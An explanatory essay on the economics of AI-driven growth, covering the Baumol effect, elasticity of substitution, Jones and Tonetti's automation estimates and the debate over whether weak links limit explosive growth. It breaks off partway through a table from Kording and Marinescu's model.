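In the 1960s, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen observed that a string quartet needed as many players and as much time to perform Schubert as it always had, yet musicians' pay had risen along with everyone else's. Orchestras and concert halls had to match the wages musicians could earn in industries where productivity was rising, so concerts became more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The Baumol effect, also called cost disease, is this tendency of slowly improving sectors to become relatively expensive and take a growing share of spending.

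Coey (2025) illustrates this effect with an economy that produces only houses and code, which people want in equal amounts. It has 100 workers, each of whom can produce one house or one unit of code a year. With 50 workers in each sector, the country produces 50 of both. If coders become four times as productive while builders stay the same, 20 coders can match the output of 80 builders, and the country produces 80 of both.

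Output has risen by 60 percent. Builders and coders still earn the same wage, because workers would otherwise switch to the better-paid job, so a house now costs as much as four units of code. Code's share of spending has fallen from 50 percent to 20 percent. However productive the coders become, 100 workers can't build more than 100 houses, so output can at most double from its original level.

### What infinite productivity would be worth

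The demand for equal amounts is an extreme case, with an elasticity of substitution of zero. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive a formula for any elasticity below one. They divide the economy's tasks into a group that becomes infinitely productive, with output F, and all the others, with output S. Total output Y is given by

Y^(−k) = a × F^(−k) + b × S^(−k), where k = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

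Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and a and b are constants. In a competitive economy, the F tasks' share of total cost, s, equals the fraction of the right-hand side that the F term contributes. As F becomes infinite, that term falls to zero, and only the fraction 1 − s remains:

(new Y)^(−k) = (1 − s) × (old Y)^(−k)

Raising both sides to the power −1/k gives the gain in output:

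new Y ÷ old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is one, so removing 80 percent of the cost multiplies output by five, just as a research project goes five times as fast when AI does 80 percent of it instantly.

| Infinitely productive tasks | Share of cost | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
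| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything but the last 5% | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At σ = 0.5, an unlimited supply of perfect software would raise the country's output by 2 percent. Unlimited cognitive work would raise it by 50 percent, about what the United States gains in 20 years of ordinary growth. At σ = 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would more than triple output. At σ = 1, even unlimited software alone would raise output without limit.

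The result also depends on how much of the economy counts as cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of labour income, or a third of GDP. With the 60 percent that Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek used, output at σ = 0.5 would rise to 2.5 times its starting level instead of 1.5 times. In the published version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) makes cognitive labour half of all inputs and still gets a gain of only 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The formula gives the same gain at σ = 0.2.

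The formula understates long-run gains because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could move into construction, nursing and repair work. If they moved at once and were as productive as the workers already there, the exponent would be 1/(1−σ). At σ = 0.5, output would then rise to 2.25 times its original level instead of 1.5 times. Accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, so the gain would start near the lower figure and move toward the higher one.

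Weak links limit how much richer partial automation can make a country, but only the pace of automation determines how many years that one-off gain takes. If the gain arrives quickly, growth can still be very fast. A rise of 2.25 times amounts to 5.6 percent a year over 15 years, or 17.6 percent a year over five. In the growth model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can likewise exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them.

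### Evidence on substitution

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based mostly on studies of how readily firms replace labour with capital. They cite a review of many such studies that puts the elasticity at 0.3, and newer work with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Part of the substitution in these studies comes from firms automating tasks. The elasticity would be lower without that automation, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as an upper limit on σ.

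They also point to computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and computers are everywhere. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, its owners' share of income should have risen sharply. In US private business, the share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Computing prices fell faster than use grew, as expected when the elasticity of substitution is below one.

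The US has so far spent a growing share of GDP on AI computing, even though newer chips deliver more computing per dollar. Spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, according to a paper quoted in Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult*. As a share of GDP, it went from a little over 0.1 percent to about 0.7 percent. This may only be the early stage of a new technology, like the late 1990s for computers, and much of the spending is a bet on future demand. But the pattern might last, according to the paper, because earlier technologies that improved this fast complemented human labour in the economy as a whole, whereas AI may become a substitute for it.

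### A fast sector and a slow one

Suppose a fast-improving sector starts with 10 percent of spending and becomes 50 percent more productive every year, while the rest of the economy improves by 1 percent a year and workers can move freely between the two. The ratio of spending on the fast sector to spending on the rest is then multiplied each year by (1.5/1.01)^(σ−1), where σ now measures how readily buyers replace one sector's products with the other's. This ratio falls by 18 percent a year when σ is 0.5 and rises by 49 percent a year when σ is 2.

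| Year | Fast sector's share, σ = 0.5 | Total growth, σ = 0.5 | Share, σ = 1 | Growth, σ = 1 | Share, σ = 2 | Growth, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4.7% | 10% | 5.1% | 10% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 10% | 5.1% | 45% | 23% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 10% | 5.1% | 85% | 43% |

All three cases assume the same technology, and growth starts at about 5 percent in each, so they would be hard to tell apart in year 0. Ten years later, total output is 1.3 times its starting level when σ is 0.5, 1.6 times when σ is 1 and 6.8 times when σ is 2.

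When σ is 0.5, most of the possible gain comes by year 10. Even an infinitely productive fast sector would raise output by only 23 percent on top of the slow sector's growth, and the gain reaches 20 percent by then.

By year 10, firms in the fast sector produce nearly nine times as much as at the start, with 85 percent fewer workers. But their prices have fallen so far that their total revenue, adjusted for inflation, is down by 80 percent. If σ is 2 instead, the sector's revenue rises almost sixtyfold.

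### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas stress that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. A textbook model will produce it with innocuous-looking numbers. Their case is that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. This fails if they want goods that still depend on messy jobs, personal relationships or scarce physical inputs.
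3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology grows explosively as a result.

The need for continued spending is another instance of the Baumol effect. In the two-sector example, growth can reach 10 percent only if the fast sector's share of spending rises as its prices fall, which happens only when σ is above one.

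The assumption about buyers matters because automation changes who has money to spend. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The income workers lose goes to the owners of capital. To sustain demand, those owners would have to spend it or invest it in new capacity, but firms invest only if they expect customers.

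If each of the five assumptions independently had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be 17 percent. They probably aren't independent, because AI that could automate research would also speed up automation elsewhere. Fast growth also doesn't always require all five, since automating production can be enough without an explosion in research. But automating production requires robots and factories, so Moll and Imas's argument is strongest over the 10 to 15 years they have in mind. They consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline and call the uncertainty around it enormous.

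*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the full terms of Moll's bet against growth of 15 percent within a year. Moll and Andrew Ho are risking $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms, only humans count in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

At these odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth by the end of 2033 is 20 percent. Someone who put the chance at 15 percent would also take Moll's side, so taking it doesn't require believing that growth above 10 percent is "extremely unlikely". The bet also wouldn't settle that claim, because growth of 12 percent in 2035 would prove Moll and Imas wrong even though Moll would have won the money the year before.

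### Ways past the slow sectors

Critics of the weak-link argument mostly accept its arithmetic, but they doubt that the list of products, the set of slow sectors and σ will stay the same.

In an essay on cost disease, Coey argues that innovation changes how easily one product can replace another. Baumol's own example illustrates this. A live quartet is no more productive than it was in Schubert's day, but recordings and broadcasts bring music to millions of people at almost no cost, and Baumol later acknowledged that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance. As slow sectors become expensive, inventors have more to gain from finding such substitutes. Coey accepts that code won't replace houses, and that technology can't satisfy a demand for something done by a human. It is hard to predict how common that demand will be, because few people have yet had to choose between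 a human and a much cheaper machine of equal quality.

New products could also sustain spending on the fast sector. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks and treats inventions as new ways of doing them, as when a tractor replaces an ox and plough. The model therefore leaves out things that nobody could buy before. Once Americans had enough clothes, they went on to buy cars and holidays. If AI produced a steady stream of new products that people wanted, the fast sector might keep its 10 percent of spending in the two-sector example. Growth would then stay at 5.1 percent. That is more than twice the recent norm, but explosive growth would require the share to rise.

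The objection that matters most for growth is that the slow sectors may not stay slow. In year 10 of the example with σ at 0.5, the slow sector takes 98.5 percent of spending, so raising the fast sector's rate of improvement from 50 to 100 percent a year would add only about a third of a percentage point to total growth. Raising the slow sector's rate from 1 to 3 percent would add two points. If the slow sector began improving by 15 percent a year, the whole economy would immediately grow by 15 percent a year.

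The same numbers imply that an inventor could earn the most by easing the bottlenecks. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that firms would therefore direct research there, and criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for having a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks together. Coey also suggests counting AI systems as a separate digital workforce that grows with investment, and doubts that relationships estimated from the past 40 years will still hold after the recent progress in AI. Coey admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them. Davidson and colleagues' model, which has separate research sectors, is a step in that direction, though it was not built to answer Jones and Tonetti.

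Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) goes further and argues that σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to do for several more decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs to grow, because robot software can now learn general skills and the remaining work is mainly ordinary hardware engineering. On this view, growth reaches at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

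The disagreement is therefore largely about when general-purpose robots will arrive, as Bayesian Investor says. The 2030 date is extrapolated from cognitive benchmarks, which are weak evidence about physical work such as wiring and nursing. Even if the robots arrived by then, σ would still matter. Bayesian Investor expects energy to become a limit after 2030, and a shortage of energy would restrict output just as a shortage of electricians would, though a country can build power stations faster than it can raise and train people.

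### Living standards and measured growth

Coey also warns against applying ordinary intuitions to slow growth of this kind. In the economy of houses and code, total growth eventually falls to zero while coders' productivity keeps growing explosively, because code's share of spending approaches zero. People would have all the code they could want, so this would be very different from a recession.

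The measured growth rate depends on which prices statisticians use. US real GDP uses weights that move with current spending, as in the table above. When σ is 0.5, growth measured this way falls to 1.6 percent by year 10. If statisticians valued the same goods at year-0 prices instead, growth would rise to 11 percent, because each unit of the fast sector's output would still count at its old, high price. A speaker on Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours* says that real GDP "is not a quantity". For most purposes the moving weights are better, because a thousandth app is worth less to its owner than the first.

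Even when the weights shift, cumulative GDP growth tracks living standards correctly if people divide their spending in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor, as Coey notes. A country that became five times as rich would have recorded a fivefold rise in GDP on the way, even if growth later stopped. With houses and code in fixed proportions, living standards can only double. Living standards could soar while measured growth stayed low throughout only if something else were happening, such as spending patterns changing with income or statisticians failing to measure some benefits.

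Coey cites the economist William Nordhaus's work on lighting. Over two centuries, lighting became vastly cheaper and better, but most of the benefit never appeared in GDP. New products cause a similar problem. They have no price in the year before they go on sale, so a price index can't record how much people gain from being able to buy them at all.

Health may be the largest gain that GDP misses. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based research could give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, and that such gains could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on economic growth. GDP would count spending on the drugs and the doctors' fees, but not the value of the extra years.

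## What past automation shows, sector by sector

US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and many of them automated parts of research. Yet none changed the long-run growth rate, as Conversable Economist notes in summarising Jones's essay. Jones says these inventions may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may do the same for a while longer.

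Whether AI is likely to follow this pattern depends partly on how earlier automation produced growth. Jones and Tonetti estimated this for US private business as a whole and for five industries. Their study is preliminary, and several results changed between the January and March 2026 versions.

### Where the gain comes from

Suppose a welder and a welding robot each cost a car factory $200 a day for the same work. Replacing the welder saves nothing on the day of the switch. Ten years later, a robot that does the same work may cost $100 a day, while a welder would be no faster than before. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, firms automate each task at the moment when machine and worker cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to TFP. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the pace of machines instead of the pace of people:

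TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, in percentage points a year. Baseline growth is people's improvement plus everything else that raises productivity, such as better products.

Official statistics cover TFP growth and capital's share, but not the other two terms. To estimate the baseline, Jones and Tonetti first use output per worker and labour's share of income to calculate how fast labour becomes more effective. Part of that growth comes from automation, because people who hand over some tasks can concentrate on the rest, which strengthens the weak links. If machines take over x percent of people's remaining tasks in a year, labour becomes x ÷ (1 − σ) percent more effective, where σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The baseline is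 the growth that remains after subtracting this contribution from automation.

In US private business between 1950 and 2023, labour became 2.3 percent more effective each year, and machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks annually. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, automation contributed 1.7 ÷ 0.7 = 2.4 points of the growth in labour's effectiveness, which leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital earned 35 percent of income, so machine productivity must have grown about 3.6 points a year faster than the baseline ((1.2 + 0.1) ÷ 0.35, calculated with unrounded inputs).

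A baseline near zero is less unfair to people than it may seem, because the official figures already remove the gains from better education. Jones and Tonetti say a graduate today would probably be only slightly better than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer.

The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If the assumption holds, the true baseline is no higher than estimated, and the true lead is no smaller.

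### Dating automation with a language model

No statistical agency records which tasks machines did in 1957. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a set of slides from January, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe how they considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They asked the model to list 150 tasks that each industry needs, then to state how far machines had taken over each task in one year of each decade. The share automated is the unweighted average across tasks. They used Google's Gemini as a check.

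For private business, the estimated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The pace has slowed slightly since 2000.

The slides call this a "heroic measurement", and in the January paper Jones and Tonetti warn that it is the key "weak link" in their results. They haven't yet repeated the exercise often enough to estimate its margin of error. The instructions to the model are also rough in places. The printed prompt for the car industry includes an instruction to consider "the fraction of farms that have automated the task", apparently left over from the agriculture prompt.

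### Five industries compared

The table gives the March estimates, with σ at 0.3. The data for private business and agriculture start in 1950, and those for the other industries cover 1987 to 2017. All figures except the last column are yearly averages.

| Sector | Remaining tasks automated | TFP growth | Baseline growth (at most) | Machines' lead (at least) | TFP growth lost without further automation (at least) |
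|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 1.2% | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 4.2% | 12.8% | 9.0% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 1.7% | −0.5% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software and other publishing | 3.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.8 points | 50% |

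Faster automation didn't always bring faster productivity growth. The software industry automated its remaining tasks twice as fast as retail, yet total factor productivity (TFP) grew at almost the same rate in both. This was partly because machines outperformed workers by a much smaller margin in software.

Computer manufacturing had by far the fastest productivity growth, but up to 9 of its 12.8 points were baseline growth. Much of that baseline growth probably reflects better products, since statisticians count a more powerful computer as more output. An industry's productivity can therefore grow very quickly without automation causing most of the growth.

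Retail's lead of 8.5 points looks surprisingly high for an industry that has automated only about half of its tasks. Capital earns a fifth of retail income, so even modest growth implies that machines improved very fast. Jones and Tonetti divide by that share, which also multiplies any error in the estimated baseline by five.

### Freezing automation in 1950

The last column of the table comes from a thought experiment in which American firms automate no new tasks after 1950, but machines keep improving at the tasks they already do. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to nearly zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. Further improvements in machines would then have added almost nothing to total output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that annual TFP growth would have been about 1.0 percentage point lower, a reduction of 87 percent.

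In the January version, with σ at 0.5, the loss was 134 percent of the growth that took place. Productivity would therefore have fallen, with an estimated baseline of −0.9 percent a year. The March results for private business show how much the estimate depends on the inputs.

| Assumption | Baseline growth (at most) | Machines' lead (at least) | TFP growth lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
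| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not reported |

Jones and Tonetti present 57 percent as the cautious figure, and it would still make automation the main source of growth. The bottom row, where automation is half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, is much more damaging to that conclusion, because the machines' lead almost disappears and the formula guarantees a loss of only a few percent. The automation rate would be that low if machines now did 64 percent of the tasks on the list instead of 81 percent, with the 1950 share unchanged. An error of that size seems quite possible when a language model is judging work across the whole economy. The experiment also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if nobody could use them for new tasks, though research would probably have changed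 direction.

The fall in capital's share also helps explain why a century of automation coincided with steady growth. *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Ben Jones and Liu, 2024) studies technology that arrives inside new equipment, such as computers, aircraft and robots. In their model, automation raises capital's share of income because machines do more of the work, while better machines lower it because the work they already do becomes cheap. The two effects can cancel out, keeping growth and capital's share constant even though people still do many of the tasks.

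The two studies disagree about how fast machines improve. Jones and Tonetti report that, by Jones and Liu's estimates, machines in manufacturing have become little more productive at the average automated task since 1960. That is hard to reconcile with a lead of three points or more in every industry. Jones and Liu infer the share of tasks automated and the quality of machines from industry data, assuming that nothing else raises productivity. Jones and Tonetti allow for other sources of growth but need ChatGPT's estimates to separate them. Past growth seems to have required automating new tasks, but economists can't yet say how much came from that and how much from better machines.

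### Simulating the next decades

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to project growth from 2020 on. In their model, higher output pays for more research, research makes machines more productive, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output again. They model AI as the latest stage of this process and give it no separate role.

Jones and Tonetti consider three possible endings for automation. In the first, machines eventually do every task. In the second, their baseline, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the third, people always do 3 percent of tasks. Growth explodes with full automation, but if some tasks always need people, it falls to about the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. Yet the three paths are almost identical for about 75 years, because the last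 3 percent of tasks hardly matter until machines do nearly everything else.

| | January 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026, machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Machines' lead | 5 points | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth per person at the start | 1.4% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Output per person in 2040, relative to trend | 1.04 times | 1.03 times | 2.4 times |
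| Output per person in 2060, relative to trend | 1.19 times | 1.13 times | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |
| Strength of the feedback loop (Φ) | 1.40 | 0.95 | 2.06 |

The trend is what output per person would be if growth stayed at its initial rate or, in the last column, at 2 percent. Critics have most often quoted the January results, which are 4 percent above trend by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060. Jones's May 2026 slides contain slightly higher figures than the March paper.

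The bottom row of the table measures how strongly the feedback loop reinforces itself. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation based on quantities they have estimated:

Φ ≈ [people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)] ÷ growth of total output

For private business, this is (0.5 + 2.4) ÷ 3, or about one. Above one, growth explodes even with a constant population. Below one, growth per person eventually settles at a steady rate:

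long-run growth per person = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

With population growth of 1 percent and Φ at 0.95, the long-run growth rate is 19 percent a year. It would be 9 percent with Φ at 0.90 and 49 percent at 0.98, and above one it has no limit. The inputs are far too uncertain to distinguish between these cases, so we can learn very little about long-run growth from the simulations.

The acceleration is slow even on the path to 19 percent, where growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In the January version, Φ was well above one, but Jones and Tonetti calculated that income would become infinite only after 1 ÷ (0.40 × 0.014) = 178 years. The loop starts from growth of 1.4 percent a year, so each round adds little at first.

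### Machines that improve as fast as in the computer industry

In the faster scenario, machines' productivity across the economy grows 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people's, the rate estimated for the computer industry. Economic growth per person passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In Jones's May slides, the figures are 7.3 percent by 2030 and 13 percent by 2040. Even with a feedback loop twice as strong as a growth explosion requires, the explosion takes nearly 40 years, because machines first have to take over the weak links.

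The slides call this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", but the name exaggerates its speed. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 41 percent a year. In the scenario, machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, so their advantage doubles only about every seven years. The scenario uses the rate at which machines improved at the tasks involved in making computers, not the rate at which chips improved. It also leaves out the 9 points of baseline growth that made the computer industry exceptional.

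The simulation's dates also don't match actual US growth. It begins in 2020 with growth of more than 4 percent per person and reaches about 5 percent by 2026, rates the US economy has not come close to sustaining. The scenario is more useful as a picture of what could happen once machines everywhere begin to improve this fast, whenever that is.

### Would AI break the pattern?

Responding to the January version, Coey points out that a growth economist would have recognised all of the model's building blocks ten years ago. The model also can't represent AI that improves AI, because it has only a single stock of ideas. Coey also doubts that the idea production function will stay the same. AI could make new ideas easier to find by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and it could help them choose better experiments.

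Such a small change could matter a great deal in the long run. Jones and Tonetti set β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, at 3. If AI lowered it to 2.8, Φ would rise from 0.95 to 1.02, putting the economy on a path to explosive growth. But with Φ so close to one, the explosion would still develop very slowly.

Higher research productivity would have a quicker effect. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti tested a one-time 25 percent increase beyond what the model already generates. Output per person after 20 years was then 22 percent above trend instead of 4 percent, or about one extra percentage point of growth a year. They call the 25 percent figure arbitrary, but the result suggests that a moderate improvement in research could offset much of the drag from weak links over two decades, though it would not bring growth near 30 percent.

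Coey also objects that the model has either a machine or a person do each task, so a better machine never makes a person better at a human task. In practice, people often use AI while doing the work themselves. An electrician who gets a correct diagnosis from a phone may rewire a building faster, even though no robot can do the job. If much of the remaining work is like this, AI would speed up the weak links before it could automate them.

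Bayesian Investor expects the automation rate to break from its past trend, because Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that transfer what they learn from one task to another. Bayesian Investor thinks their model would produce growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 if it assumed earlier automation.

At the historical rate, with machines taking over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the share of tasks done by people would take 41 years to halve from its 2023 level of 19 percent. For that share to fall to 1 percent by 2040, the rate would have to be about 17 percent a year, ten times as high. Past data offer only slight support for expecting such an acceleration. The estimated automation rate rose substantially over the period in software, but not in private business as a whole.

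There are also reasons to expect the last tasks to be automated slowly. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models automation that depends on data from earlier production. In this model, full automation is always slow in the long run, with each halving of people's share of tasks taking longer than the one before. Growth can still explode as capital accumulates, while wages stagnate. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI in research, points out that Davidson and colleagues' model can also reach a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

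Past data are a better guide to how a given amount of automation affects output than to how fast AI will automate tasks. Evidence that tasks are complements comes from many industries and decades, and would probably still apply in the early years of a surge. The past automation rate is an average of what earlier machines could do, so it would no longer be a useful guide if robots could do most physical work.

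### Tests for an approaching singularity

If the long-run paths look the same for decades, economists may not be able to tell from growth alone which one an economy is on. William Nordhaus looked for other signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, published as a working paper in 2015 and in a journal in 2021. In his model, the economy reaches a singularity if information technology can readily replace other inputs, with an elasticity of substitution above one. Computing should then make up a growing share of both spending and production as it becomes cheaper. The paper's main tests compare these predictions with US data.

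| What the test measures | Expected before a singularity | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on information goods as prices fall | Share of total spending rises | Not found |
| Productivity | Growth speeds up | Not found |
| Wages | Growth speeds up | Not found |
| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Not found |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly |
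| Information equipment and software as a share of capital | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly |

The test on wages reflects Nordhaus's model, in which wages rise rapidly even as labour's share of income shrinks. This may seem surprising, since a singularity could make workers unnecessary, but in the model the number of workers stays limited while capital becomes abundant, so each worker has ever more equipment.

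Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. At their recent pace, even the two measures moving in the expected direction would take on the order of a century to reach the levels associated with a singularity.

Jones and Tonetti's data allow a partial update of Nordhaus's measures. Capital's share of private business income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would take almost 150 years to reach 100 percent. The rise may not reflect automation, because wages also fall as a share of firms' income when firms gain market power and raise prices. The income share of computers, which is close to Nordhaus's last measure, has fallen since 2000. The boom in spending on AI computing since 2023 may have begun to reverse that decline.

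These tests can detect some surges much earlier than others. If machines across the economy began improving as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth would rise by several percentage points within two decades, and the productivity test would detect it. If growth followed a path like Jones and Tonetti's slower one, it would rise by only a few tenths of a percentage point over the same period, too little to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations.

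## Why computer-based work would change before physical work

An economy-wide automation rate averages over very different tasks. Tractors and welding robots took over much physical work long before computers could write a letter. Several recent models assume that AI will reverse this order, changing cognitive work first and physical work, such as building, nursing and repair, later.

### What sets the order

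A firm saves money by giving a task to AI when:

cost of running the AI + cost of checking and correcting its work < cost of a person's work

The cost of running AI is falling much faster than the cost of robots. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, report that the price of a given AI task, such as writing text, has been halving about every six months. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving about every 13 years. (The robot prices come from a 2021 analysis, so the last few years are a projection.) If a machine now costs 16 times as much as a person for some task, its cost has to halve four times to match the person's. That would take two years at AI's pace and 52 years at the robots' pace. In practice the gap may be smaller, because better software lets the same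 robot do more kinds of work.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo describes each task by the computing power AI needs to match a person at it. In his account, the order of automation depends on whether computing power is scarce. If it is, firms start with the tasks that need the least of it, at least among tasks that call for the same skill. If it is plentiful, they automate each task as soon as researchers work out how.

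A task that AI can do may still be too expensive to automate. *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), cites a study estimating that employing people for tasks computer vision can already do will make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

The other cost, checking the AI's work, may hardly fall at all. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that chatbots and image generators succeeded early because users can easily judge the results. Checking longer and more complex tasks is expensive, because mistakes take time to show and few experts can spot them. Suppose a lawyer charging $200 an hour needs ten hours to prepare a contract. If AI drafts it for $20 and the lawyer spends four hours checking the draft, the cost falls from $2,000 to $820. Checking accounts for $800 of that, so making the AI free would save only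 another $20.

AI can also start sooner on work that is already digital, because nobody has to build new equipment first. About 60 percent of workers could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, so such work makes up much of the economy. In a measure used by Korinek and colleagues, tasks for which people make significant use of Claude take up an average of 22 percent of working time in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in all others.

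Laws and preferences can delay automation even where AI is cheap and reliable. Many courts admit only licensed lawyers, and some patients want a human doctor. Restrepo argues that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a "human touch", since few parents would refuse their sick child a far better AI doctor just because it lacked warmth. Thompson and colleagues reply that in sport, people pay partly for human struggle and achievement, so machines can't replace athletes.

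### Six sectors

Applying these factors to six sectors gives a rough order. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Sector | Work that AI could do first | How people check it | What slows the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Writing and testing code | Automatic tests, often within minutes | Unclear requirements, security risks |
| Finance and law | Research, drafting, routine analysis | Accounts must balance, but a bad contract may surface only in a dispute | Licences, liability, court appearances |
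| Laboratory science | Reading, data analysis, planning experiments | Running the experiment | Bench work, slow biological processes |
| Medicine | Records, triage, reading scans | Further tests and follow-up | Licences, hands-on procedures, patients' trust |
| Construction | Designs, cost estimates, permit applications | Calculations and inspections | Irregular sites, building codes, materials |
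| Personal care | Scheduling, records | Asking and observing the client | Physical contact, safety, preference for people |

Software has the fewest obstacles and personal care probably has the most. The order in between is much less certain because every sector mixes cognitive and physical work. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to its economic scenarios, divides a nurse's job into tasks. AI might chart vital signs and order supplies by itself, and could help the nurse draft discharge instructions, but it can't bathe a patient. Kording and Marinescu class surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching as physical work, although all three take a lot of thought.

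The digital parts of medicine could change before those of law, despite strict licensing, because a biopsy may reveal a misread scan within weeks, while a badly drafted clause can go unnoticed for ten years. AI could soon plan most laboratory experiments without much increase in the number of finished drugs. Some physical work may also change early, since moving boxes in a warehouse designed for machines could be easier to automate than negotiating a merger.

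Fast progress in cognitive work can also raise demand for physical work. In an example from Anthropic, AI speeds up designs and permits, so more construction projects go ahead and builders' wages rise.

### Intelligence saturation

Kording, an AI researcher, and Marinescu, an economist, built a model around this order in a working paper for the Brookings Institution. Its intelligence sector does the work that people could do remotely, and its physical sector does the work that has to happen in a particular place. Most products need both. A school, for example, needs lesson plans as well as a teacher in the room. Total output Y combines physical output P and intelligence output I in a formula of the same form as Jones and Tonetti's:

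Y^(−k) = b × P^(−k) + (1 − b) × I^(−k), where k = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

Here b is the weight on physical output and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors. Nobody has measured σ directly, so Kording and Marinescu set it at 0.6, a mid-range estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Because σ is below one, physical output caps total output however large I becomes, which they call "intelligence saturation".

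AI takes over a growing share of tasks in the intelligence sector, and workers move between sectors until wages are equal. Since AI lowers the value of extra workers in the intelligence sector, most of the movement is towards physical work. Solving the model with the paper's baseline values gives these results:

| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in the physical sector | Output (start = 1) | Wage (start = 1) |
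|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
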